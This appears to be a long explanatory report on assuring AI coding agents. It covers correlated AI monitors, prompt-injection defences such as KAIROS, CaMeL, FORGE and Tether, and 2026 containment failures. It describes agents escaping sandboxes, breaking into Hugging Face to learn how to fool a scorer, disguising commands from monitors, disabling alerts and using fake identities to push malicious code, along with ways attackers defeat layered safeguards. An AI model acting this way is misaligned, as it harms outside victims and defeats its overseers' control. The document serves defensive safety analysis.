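*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding any number of similarly correlated judges would keep the total below 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their votes had been independent.

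Some of Kohli's items were ambiguous sentences on which people also disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But how hard people found the items explained only about 7% of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent voters. Models also share errors in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

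None of these experiments measured how often two monitors overlook the same back door. The overlap could be smaller or larger for rare, harmful actions than for exam questions. Until somebody measures it, the company has little basis for assuming a β of 1% between two language models.

### Shared causes around the model

The coding agent's safeguards can also fail together for reasons that have nothing to do with language models:

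| Shared cause | What can fail together | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | The agent, the AI reviewer and the AI monitor overlook the same flaw | Add a different kind of check, such as a person or a conventional program |
| Same cloud account | An intruder with administrator rights changes the gate, silences the monitor and reads the credentials | Use separate accounts with separate keys |
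| Same administrator | One mistaken or deceived person relaxes every setting | Require two people to approve changes to safeguards |
| Same misconfigured network | Traffic goes around the gate and out of the monitor's sight | Record traffic at the outer edge, on equipment that another team configures |

A deployment diagram may show the gate and the monitor as separate boxes but omit the account that controls both. Shared infrastructure mattered in several of the 2026 incidents. Looking for shared causes therefore means asking what each safeguard depends on, and what those things depend on in turn.

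### A fire and an adversary

A fire can defeat several safeguards at once, but it does so by chance. Engineers can therefore estimate how often fires of various kinds would defeat both links in a weapon, and average over them. As with a single safeguard, such an average does not limit how often an attacker succeeds, because an attacker searches for inputs that get past both the gate and the monitor.

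An attacker may also be able to defeat the safeguards one at a time. Suppose each try has a one-in-1,000 chance of beating the gate and the same chance of beating the monitor. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about a million tries on average. But if the attacker can tell from a refusal which safeguard caught the attack, and can keep the part that already works, the average falls to about 2,000, because the 1,000 tries for each safeguard are added rather than multiplied. The company can make this harder by hiding the reason for a refusal from the agent, limiting retries and investigating the first failed attempt.

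A β estimated from accidents doesn't cover this case. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) propose a separate, threat-based analysis that starts from a catalogue of methods attackers use. For the coding agent, that would mean checking which safeguards would still work against each method, such as a planted instruction or a stolen administrator password.

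### Why add layers anyway

Ee and colleagues nevertheless recommend several layers of defence for advanced AI, following the American nuclear regulator's principle that nobody should rely exclusively on one layer, however robust. One of their examples is the Goldsboro accident, in which a crash defeated three of a bomb's four safety mechanisms. The accident supports having the fourth mechanism, but it also shows that the four together gave much less protection than their number suggested.

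The arithmetic also supports layering safeguards, as long as nobody overstates the result. With a β of 1%, the gate and the monitor together still let through only about one-ninetieth as many harmful releases as the gate alone. Even with a β of 60%, adding the monitor stops 40% of the harmful releases that the gate misses.

A second layer is perhaps most valuable when the company is wrong about the first. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the gate has an undiscovered flaw that makes it useless. If the company relies on the gate alone, each harmful release has about a 5% chance of getting through, however well the gate did in testing. Adding a monitor that misses one in 1,000 harmful releases and doesn't share the flaw reduces this to about five in 100,000. The monitor also warns the company about the gate, because every harmful release it catches is one that the gate should have stopped.

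However, each layer adds software and credentials that can fail or give an attacker another way in. A reviewer who expects the monitor to catch mistakes may also read the code less carefully. Knight and Leveson complained that almost nobody had compared N-version programming with spending the same money on better testing or proofs.

The company should therefore choose a next layer that fails in different ways from the layers it already has. If it already has an AI reviewer, a second one is probably a poor choice, even if it is very accurate. Releasing each new version to a few customers first would limit the damage from many faults that both reviewers missed, but it would not expose a back door that stays inactive until everyone has installed the new version.

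## How well do hardened components work around AI agents?

The software company's release gate is hypothetical, but in 2026 several research groups built gates for AI agents and measured how many attacks the gates stopped and how much they reduced the agents' useful work. Most of the tests involve *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or a bug report. The attack can work because the model receives the user's instructions and the outside text together and doesn't reliably tell them apart.

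### Five candidates for hardening

The company has at least five components worth hardening. One is the isolation boundary around the agent, often a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The others are the action gate, a credential store that never hands out its keys, release approval, and a shutdown mechanism that stops the agent and withdraws its access.

Each has a rough counterpart among the design principles for nuclear weapons, although the comparison comes from neither Sandia nor the builders of agent monitors:

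| Component | Closest nuclear principle | What they share | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation boundary | Isolation | A barrier with few openings | A weapon sits idle behind its barrier, while an agent needs files and network access all day |
| Action gate | Isolation (the strong link in the barrier) | It stays shut without the right input | A strong link waits for one signal, while a gate has to judge thousands of different actions |
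| Credential store | Incompatibility | The dangerous part doesn't hold the secret that enables it | The agent can ask the store to use a key at any time |
| Release approval | Incompatibility | A valid signature won't arise by accident | A reviewer can sign the wrong thing |
| Shutdown | Inoperability | It removes something that every harmful action needs | A weak link fails by itself in a fire, while a shutdown usually needs someone to notice the problem |

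The remaining principle, independence, applies to the components as a set. It is hard to achieve if the boundary, the gate and the shutdown mechanism all run on the same host computer.

The biggest difference is in incompatibility. A signal that accidents are unlikely to imitate is enough to protect against a fire or a short circuit, but someone who plants an instruction is deliberately trying to produce that signal, and the agent may end up helping them.

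One advantage of software over steel is that every copy of a program is identical. A software gate therefore has no manufacturing variation, whereas the failure temperature of a strong link varies from unit to unit. A proof about one copy of the gate holds for every copy, though all copies also share any flaw.

### A monitor at the edge of the virtual machine

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) puts a reference monitor at the boundary of the virtual machine in which a coding agent runs. Many other gates check the agent's tool calls instead, so they might approve a request to run a script without determining what the script will do. KAIROS monitors what crosses the boundary: changes to files in the working directory, network requests, and the task and reply that pass between the agent and its user. Tool calls and scripts written by the agent look the same there, because both end in file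 and network operations. The agent also doesn't have to be modified, so the monitor can work with closed-source products.

The monitor can release an effect, refuse it, or defer it, which means holding it while the agent carries on. A short policy from the company's operator decides first. It asks three questions in order:

1. Does a rule forbid the effect? If so, the monitor refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer the effect, such as an address or a command, come from a trusted source?
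3. May the data it carries go to that destination?

If the second and third answers are both yes, the monitor releases the effect. Otherwise it passes the decision to an *oracle*, which is a second language model by default but can also be a person. The oracle compares the effect with the user's task and the record of the agent's actions. It can release or refuse what the policy deferred, but it can't overrule a refusal.

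The monitor holds different types of effects in different ways. It writes file changes to a copy that only the agent can see. If a request would change something on another computer, the monitor holds it at the boundary while the agent works with a stand-in reply. A request that fetches information can't wait, because the agent needs the answer, so the oracle has to decide before the request goes out.

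Waiting gives the oracle more evidence. In Hempel and colleagues' example, Alice asks her agent to set up a code repository, and an attacker's setup guide includes a step to install a script that runs whenever somebody saves changes to the repository's history. Legitimate guides often include such scripts too, so refusing would break normal work, but allowing it might leave a malicious script in place. KAIROS holds the new file and lets the agent continue. When the agent later saves its changes, the script runs and tries to send Alice's private key to the attacker. The policy blocks that request, and the oracle, which can now tell what the script was for, discards the file.

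### Guaranteed confinement, measured authorization

Hempel and colleagues distinguish two properties. *Confinement* means every effect passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and nobody outside ever observes a refused effect. *Authorization* means the monitor releases the right effects.

Confinement doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, so it holds whether a harmful action results from an injection, a misaligned model or an ordinary mistake. It relies on the trusted computing base, which consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer. Hempel and colleagues assume that these work correctly, and they exclude escapes from the virtual machine from their threat model. They also assume that the agent has no other channel to the outside and that the model provider doesn't cooperate with the attacker, because the monitor allows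 traffic to the provider.

The guarantee follows from the design, assuming the code implements it. This is a strong assumption, because a modern host operating system is far larger than the one Anderson's panel thought too big to analyse. But the model, the agent's software and the oracle are all outside the trusted base, so the company can replace any of them without weakening confinement.

Authorization has no such guarantee. The monitor can't follow a value through a language model, so it compares text. An address in an outgoing request counts as trusted if it matches an address in the user's task or in another trusted source. This works only if the agent doesn't disguise where its values come from. The oracle can also make mistakes, and it has to read the attacker's text to judge it. So Hempel and colleagues can only measure how often the policy and the oracle together make the right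 choice.

One test of KAIROS, a monitor for AI agents, used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated applications, such as a bank, and 629 cases in which the agent reads an instruction planted by an attacker. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, 47.0% of the attacks succeeded when there was no defence and 2.7% succeeded with KAIROS. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% without it. Each configuration ran only once, so this difference of about two tasks is too small to show that KAIROS helps, but the monitor evidently didn't prevent much useful work.

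Hempel and colleagues then tried a strict version that refused everything the policy could not approve. The attack success rate stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks when there was no attack. The fixed policy therefore provided nearly all the security, and the oracle restored the usefulness that would have been lost with the policy alone. In attack-free runs of the normal version, the policy released 83% of the effects, and the oracle released all but one of the effects referred to it.

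The strict version is closer to a strong link, because a fixed rule makes every decision. But few companies would keep a coding agent that fails more than half its tasks, so they would probably loosen the policy. A loosened policy could easily be worse than a fallible oracle.

Open-ended work is harder to protect without making the agent less useful. AgentDyn is a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to keep planning as it discovers new information. On this benchmark, KAIROS reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%. Later steps often depended on an effect that the monitor was holding. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, but tasks that continued past two or more kept 62%, which is discouraging for longer work such as a three-day coding task.

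In a third benchmark, an automated attacker rewrote its injections over six rounds, and 8.8% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. Hempel and colleagues call the 8.8% a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker can achieve, because this one learned only whether each attempt had worked. The company should not read 2.7% as the chance that a determined attacker succeeds.

None of these benchmarks tested the virtual machine. Their tools exist only inside the benchmark program, so there was no boundary for it to enforce, and an adapter turned each tool call into an event for the monitor. The results therefore concern only authorization, and they may overstate how well it works, because a named tool with labelled arguments gives the monitor more information than a raw file operation or network request would.

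The prototype also doesn't control access to the credentials the agent keeps inside its virtual machine, so the company would still need a separate store for its release key and customer passwords.

### What other designs prove and what they cost

*CaMeL*, a design from 2025, works inside the agent's software. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the task. A second, quarantined model reads outside text but can't choose actions. A restricted interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. An injected instruction might corrupt a summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

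In Hempel and colleagues' AgentDojo runs, only 0.2% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, fewer than against KAIROS, but the agent completed only 38.0% of its tasks when not under attack. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) cite a completion rate of 77% for CaMeL. Hempel and colleagues had nobody to approve blocked actions, which may explain part of the gap. They left CaMeL out of the open-ended benchmark because it sets its whole program before the task begins. Setting the program in advance would also make debugging difficult, because each error message determines what to try next.

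Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives computer-checked proofs of theorems about agents that plan first in this way. The definition of security compares the agent with an imaginary copy that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys outside text. The agent is secure if it lets an attacker distinguish only secrets that the copy would also let them distinguish. An assistant whose job is to send Alice's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting can therefore do so and still be secure, but it isn't secure if an injection makes it send her password reset code as well.

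According to one theorem, injections can't add any leaks if a monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives them back. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each injection causes a single call and that the attacker can't observe the timing of the agent's steps. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every call also counts as secure, so whether the agent can still do its work has to be checked separately. For example, a coding agent that lost network access when it opened its first bug report would be safe from many attacks, but it couldn't finish many of its tasks.

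Dongol's work also applies to release approval. If Alice approves the use of a tool, an injected call may use up her approval for something she never saw. Approving the exact contents of a message prevents this, because only that message can go out. The company's reviewer should likewise sign a specific finished program, and the gate should refuse anything that differs from it by even one byte.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that checks an agent's actions without needing a fixed plan. FORGE keeps a graph of which messages, files and tool results could have influenced each action, and checks the action against rules written in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a secret file could have influenced it. The agent can still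 read both files and send other emails.

FORGE guarantees that a forbidden action never runs, as long as every relevant action reaches the gate and the graph contains every relevant influence. The policy also has to be right. On AgentDojo, with an agent that already received repeated reminders of the user's request, FORGE reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of attack-free tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

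A gate can make an agent more useful. In simulated airline customer service, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% when FORGE enforced rules on matters such as cancellations and baggage. Following these rules was part of the job, and a refusal came with feedback, so the agent presumably had a chance to correct its mistakes.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that run arbitrary commands. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. It also attaches a label to each file. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the label "sensitive" moved with the copied data.

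Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their policy in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. One is that data labelled secret never reaches an outside host. The proofs cover action sequences of any length, but the actions are abstract ones such as "copy" and "upload". Tether has to translate real commands into these actions, and Sistla and colleagues tested that translation but did not prove it correct. In their first round of attacks on the system, 40% succeeded. They fixed the gaps in the translation, which no proof about the policy would have revealed, and by the third version no attacks succeeded.

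In a replay of recorded coding-agent runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Auto Mode, a language-model-based monitor in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, blocked 91.6% of the attacks and 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy as text, Auto Mode blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also fewer attacks (89.2%).

The perfect score may overstate how well Tether would perform in use. By the 3/n rule, 344 successes support a miss rate below about 0.9%, and only for similar attacks. Sistla and colleagues included only runs in which Tether could trace every action, and they had used benchmark runs to refine the policy. False alarms could also outnumber real ones. If 100 of every 100,000 tasks contained an attack, Tether would stop those 100 and about 4,700 harmless tasks, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

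| System | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | Nothing leaves the virtual machine unless the monitor releases it | The isolation layer, host and monitor work, and no other channel exists | Little on AgentDojo, but the strict version completes only 42.7% of tasks |
| CaMeL | Outside text can't add steps to the program | The agent acts only through tools that the interpreter controls | 38.0% of AgentDojo tasks completed, against 82.7% without a defence |
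| FORGE | An action that the policy forbids never runs | Every relevant action reaches the gate, and the graph of influences is complete | 62.5% of AgentDojo tasks completed, against 83.7% with reminders alone |
| Tether | Seven properties hold for every sequence of abstract actions | The translation into abstract actions is right, and the host and proxy work | 4.7% of harmless runs stopped |

The table can't show which system is best, because only the rows for KAIROS and CaMeL come from the same experiment. FORGE's runs used a different set-up, and Tether's used different tasks. All four systems depend on the no-bypass condition.

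### When the trusted base contains language models

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that would control their identities, the text they receive, their memories and their actions. Its trusted base is much harder to verify than a small gate because it includes a registry that issues identities; a local kernel; three adapters through which agents reach models, tools and storage; checks inside the Linux kernel; and the cryptography that connects these parts.

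That list leaves out two language models, which Zou and colleagues add when they discuss the system's limits. One filters outside text before it reaches the agent, and the other checks proposed actions. Both belong in the trusted base because their decisions directly affect what gets through. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how well these models resist attacks, and that the trusted base is large and could be smaller. They suggest investigating whether the deterministic checks would be enough without the models.

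The paper lists other limits. Anyone who obtained the registry's signing key could forge the identity of any agent. An agent that kept an old password or direct access to files could bypass the adapters. Machine-checked proofs and thorough tests are still to come, and it isn't clear who would write correct policies for all the agents and tools.

A monitor that includes a language model seems unable to meet Anderson's third requirement, that it be small enough to analyse completely. Engineers can't read a model's weights the way they read a program, and the weights depend on training data and software that few customers could inspect. If the monitor is built on the same model as the agent, it may also make the same mistakes.

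KAIROS also uses a language model, as an oracle, but gives it less power. If the oracle always gave the wrong answer, many bad effects would get out, but every effect would still go through the monitor, and the oracle could not release anything that a rule forbids. The company can check any design the same way, by asking which harms would still be impossible if every language model in it were wrong. Those are the only harms the design is guaranteed to prevent without depending on a model.

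### Harms that a gate can and cannot exclude

A gate can block harms that a program can recognise without judging anyone's intentions, such as an unsigned release or a change to a protected file. It blocks them reliably only if the trusted base is sound and nothing can bypass the gate.

Hempel and colleagues explicitly exclude harm that comes only from the text of the agent's reply. For example, the coding agent could tell the reviewer that a change is a small correction when it actually weakens the login system. Saying so breaks no rule about files or networks, but the reviewer may then sign the release, and the gate will correctly let it through.

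A gate also can't stop a bad action that falls within the authority the agent needs for its work. Sistla and colleagues give the example of a malicious change to code in a file the agent may edit. They estimate that judging 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other would require inspecting the content. No formal monitor could stop such attacks without also blocking useful work.

Better rules can reduce these harms. ConfGuard protects an agent that orders maintenance for machines such as jet engines. An order to replace a healthy engine can come from a permitted tool and trusted data, so a check on permissions and sources would let it through. Arunkumar and colleagues add a rule from physics that an engine's estimated remaining life must never rise and can fall by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. The rule cut the share of sensor readings on which a hidden attacker could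 succeed against a healthy engine from 52.9% to 4.6%, while sending 2.7% of genuine readings to a person.

Even there, the gate checks only how urgent the work is, and Arunkumar and colleagues report that it doesn't stop injections that corrupt other parts of the work order. The software company has even less to base such a check on, because there is no law for source code like the steady ageing of an engine.

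## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

Between April and September 2026, agents at several organisations reached the real internet and attacked, or tried to attack, computers unrelated to their tasks. Unlike the benchmark attacks, these were not planned by researchers.

Most of the agents were taking part in *cyber evaluations*, in which testers measure how dangerous a model's hacking skills are by asking it to hack practice systems. The testers usually switch off the filters that would block hacking, so that they can measure everything the model can do. Anthropic points out in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. With the filters off, containment therefore becomes a critical component, whether or not anyone has hardened it for that role.

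### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The agents got out through Artifactory, OpenAI's package service. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and the company's longer technical report trace the trouble to May, two months before the break-in.

The early signs came from ordinary training tasks. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach, so it tried unsuccessfully to attack the package service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Agents could leave such notes without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them a shared login with write access to the service. By 26 May, they had also exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

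According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the service down, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator access to it. The company rebuilt the service, closed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

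From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its agents only on 20 July, after an alarm about activity on its own network. Agents had meanwhile taken control of a research cluster there.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of individual runs. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the message board, and about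 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents could already produce the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found the answers.

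OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down as it works. These covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not the evaluations involved in the attack. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it had already studied. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the records the researchers evaluated. The disguises were small in scale but could mislead a monitor that relies on such records.

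The outside investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine OpenAI's response or its planned fixes. The account of missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, though the company had little reason to exaggerate them.

### A connection left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All six used test environments from Irregular, an outside company that runs security evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open without either company knowing.

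In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. An older model, Opus 4.7, took credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

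The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed anything. A spot check of Anthropic's records would probably have missed the problem too, because a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six affected runs.

Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) reports a similar OpenAI case at Irregular. A misconfiguration gave OpenAI's agents internet access, and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website, treating it as part of the simulation. The two cases may or may not have come from the same mistake, but both involved competing developers that relied on Irregular for isolation. A diagram of either developer's own network would not have shown this shared dependence.

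### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the Institute (AISI) ran 122 times with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it too. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

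In the most serious case, an agent built on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. The Institute found no evidence of real harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

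Of the ten runs, nine were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers don't give reliable failure rates for the two models because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

The sandbox held, and no agent tried to break out of it. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and the Institute noticed it on 28 July because unusual traffic set off a general security alarm. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran.

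OpenAI's agents escaped again in September, after the company had started strengthening their isolation. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model.

| Case in 2026 | What the agents did | Assumption that failed | Did they break a technical barrier? |
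|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July | Reached the internet, then broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems | The isolation had no usable flaws, and the tests were safe without the usual monitors | Yes |
| OpenAI training run, September | Reached an outside chatbot | The strengthened isolation had no way out | Yes |
| Anthropic at Irregular, from April | Broke into three organisations in six runs | The test machines had no internet connection | No |
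| OpenAI at Irregular | Exploited a real website | The test machines had no internet connection | No |
| AISI, July | Took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Agents would use their internet access only for the task | No |

Green also mentions that Google's Gemini attacked some websites, and Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* says Meta has disclosed incidents involving its coding model. Both mentions are too brief to show which assumption failed.

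### Were the components just not hard enough?

OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the Hugging Face attack, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service and combined them to get out. They could not have used this route if the service had had no flaws or no internet connection.

Ordinary maintenance would have removed some of the weaknesses without a stronger design. Green criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package service in July without fixing an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI's technical report says that agents later used a recent, publicly known flaw of this kind to get further into its network.

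A supporter of hardened components could argue that the cases at Irregular also came from a missing component. That component could be a network gate that blocks every address not on a short list and lets an evaluation start only after a test connection to the outside has failed. It would have caught the open connection before any agent used it. Anthropic lists checking every internet path in advance among the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

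In OpenAI's case, that simple check could have passed. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had no direct connection, so a test connection from the sandbox would have failed as intended, even though the route through the package service was open. The gate would have failed the no-bypass condition. Only a search of everything the sandbox could reach would have revealed this.

A list of permitted addresses would also have only partly solved AISI's problem. The malicious code went to GitHub, which an engineer could easily have put on the list because it hosts a large share of the world's public software, including many security tools. A rule that allowed downloads but blocked posting would have stopped that attempt, but someone would have had to foresee that an agent might post something. AISI did not anticipate that its agents would use the internet against real people.

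### Configuration, partners and decisions

In three of the five cases in the table, the agents didn't have to break a barrier. A stronger sandbox would have made no difference at AISI, because the agents did the damage through a connection they were free to use. At Irregular, the failure came from what two companies believed about each other's work.

Decisions mattered even in the Hugging Face case. If staff had stopped the run on 27 June and investigated the message board, they could well have prevented the attack two weeks later. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

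The tasks also contributed to the hazard. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Such combinations may not be that rare. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

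Calling something a system failure is easy once everyone knows which combination of events mattered. Whole-system measures also failed. The alarm on 27 June worked, but people made the wrong decision about it, so more alarms would not necessarily have helped.

The models' behaviour also made a large difference. OpenAI later measured how often agents attacked systems outside their task during this evaluation, and found that the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the agents ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI designed the test after the incident. Reducing the number of escape attempts also doesn't guarantee that the next one will fail.

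Some newer models also behaved better than older ones, but it isn't clear why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. If it is awareness, the improvement may not carry over to real work.

The incidents support hardening the network boundary, but they more strongly support assuring the whole deployment. OpenAI could not have known that the package service was part of the boundary without analyzing the whole deployment, and Anthropic needed the same analysis to know that its partner's machines had an open connection.

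Most of the evidence comes from tests with safeguards switched off, and AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. A software company that keeps its safeguards on should therefore expect fewer attempts from its coding agent. But the agent would have a package service, a shared login and sometimes a ticket that cannot be completed, much like the agents that first left notes for one another in May.

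### What OpenAI and AISI changed

OpenAI's measures address both the components and the way they fit together. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents ran. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that such code can still reach. OpenAI's reason is that a ban on direct internet access had not been enough when agents could exploit a shared service that had access.

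The technical report concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that each security objective needs several independent controls. It also warns that a guarantee can stop holding, because small changes over days or weeks can open an unnoticed gap. OpenAI therefore plans to have its own models attack its boundaries continuously. This could reveal a new gap soon after it opens, although an attacking model may share blind spots with the agents or with the engineers who built the defences.

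OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in an evaluation. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Agents can do a lot in that time. In the July attack, they exchanged an average of nearly 300 messages and files every half hour over the five days that the outside investigation covered. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

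OpenAI is also setting clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop or restart a run. It is training models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it reports three changes:

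- It has tightened its controls on internet access, which its staff must now justify instead of granting by default.
- It monitors evaluations while they run, because its general security alarm had noticed the July activity only after the fact.
- It has reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments, including whether agents can solve the tasks by the intended route.

With this first phase complete, the Institute said it could resume most evaluations. Its August report had stated the principle behind the changes, that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

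### Later findings and California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This is a whole-system argument, since he blames the choice of model, the test environment and the supervision together.

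According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes during the September escape, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If this is true and the alert counted as severe, the response took about four times as long as OpenAI's 30-minute rule allows. It would also mean that detection had improved more than the ability to act on it.

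The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made 27 such incidents public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself, and that they are not 80 separately confirmed attacks. The number is weak evidence of how many outsiders were harmed, but if it is correct, the public cases are a minority of the known failures.

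Bonta also cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If a plan relies on monitors as a second layer, they therefore need the same protection from the agent as the gate does.

Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the allegations at the time of the November reports.

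## How is a whole deployment assured?

In 2026, agents at Irregular and AISI attacked outsiders without breaking any technical barrier. Engineers have known for decades about accidents of this kind, in which every part works as specified but the system still fails. Much of whole-system assurance grew out of attempts to explain them.

### Accidents without a broken part

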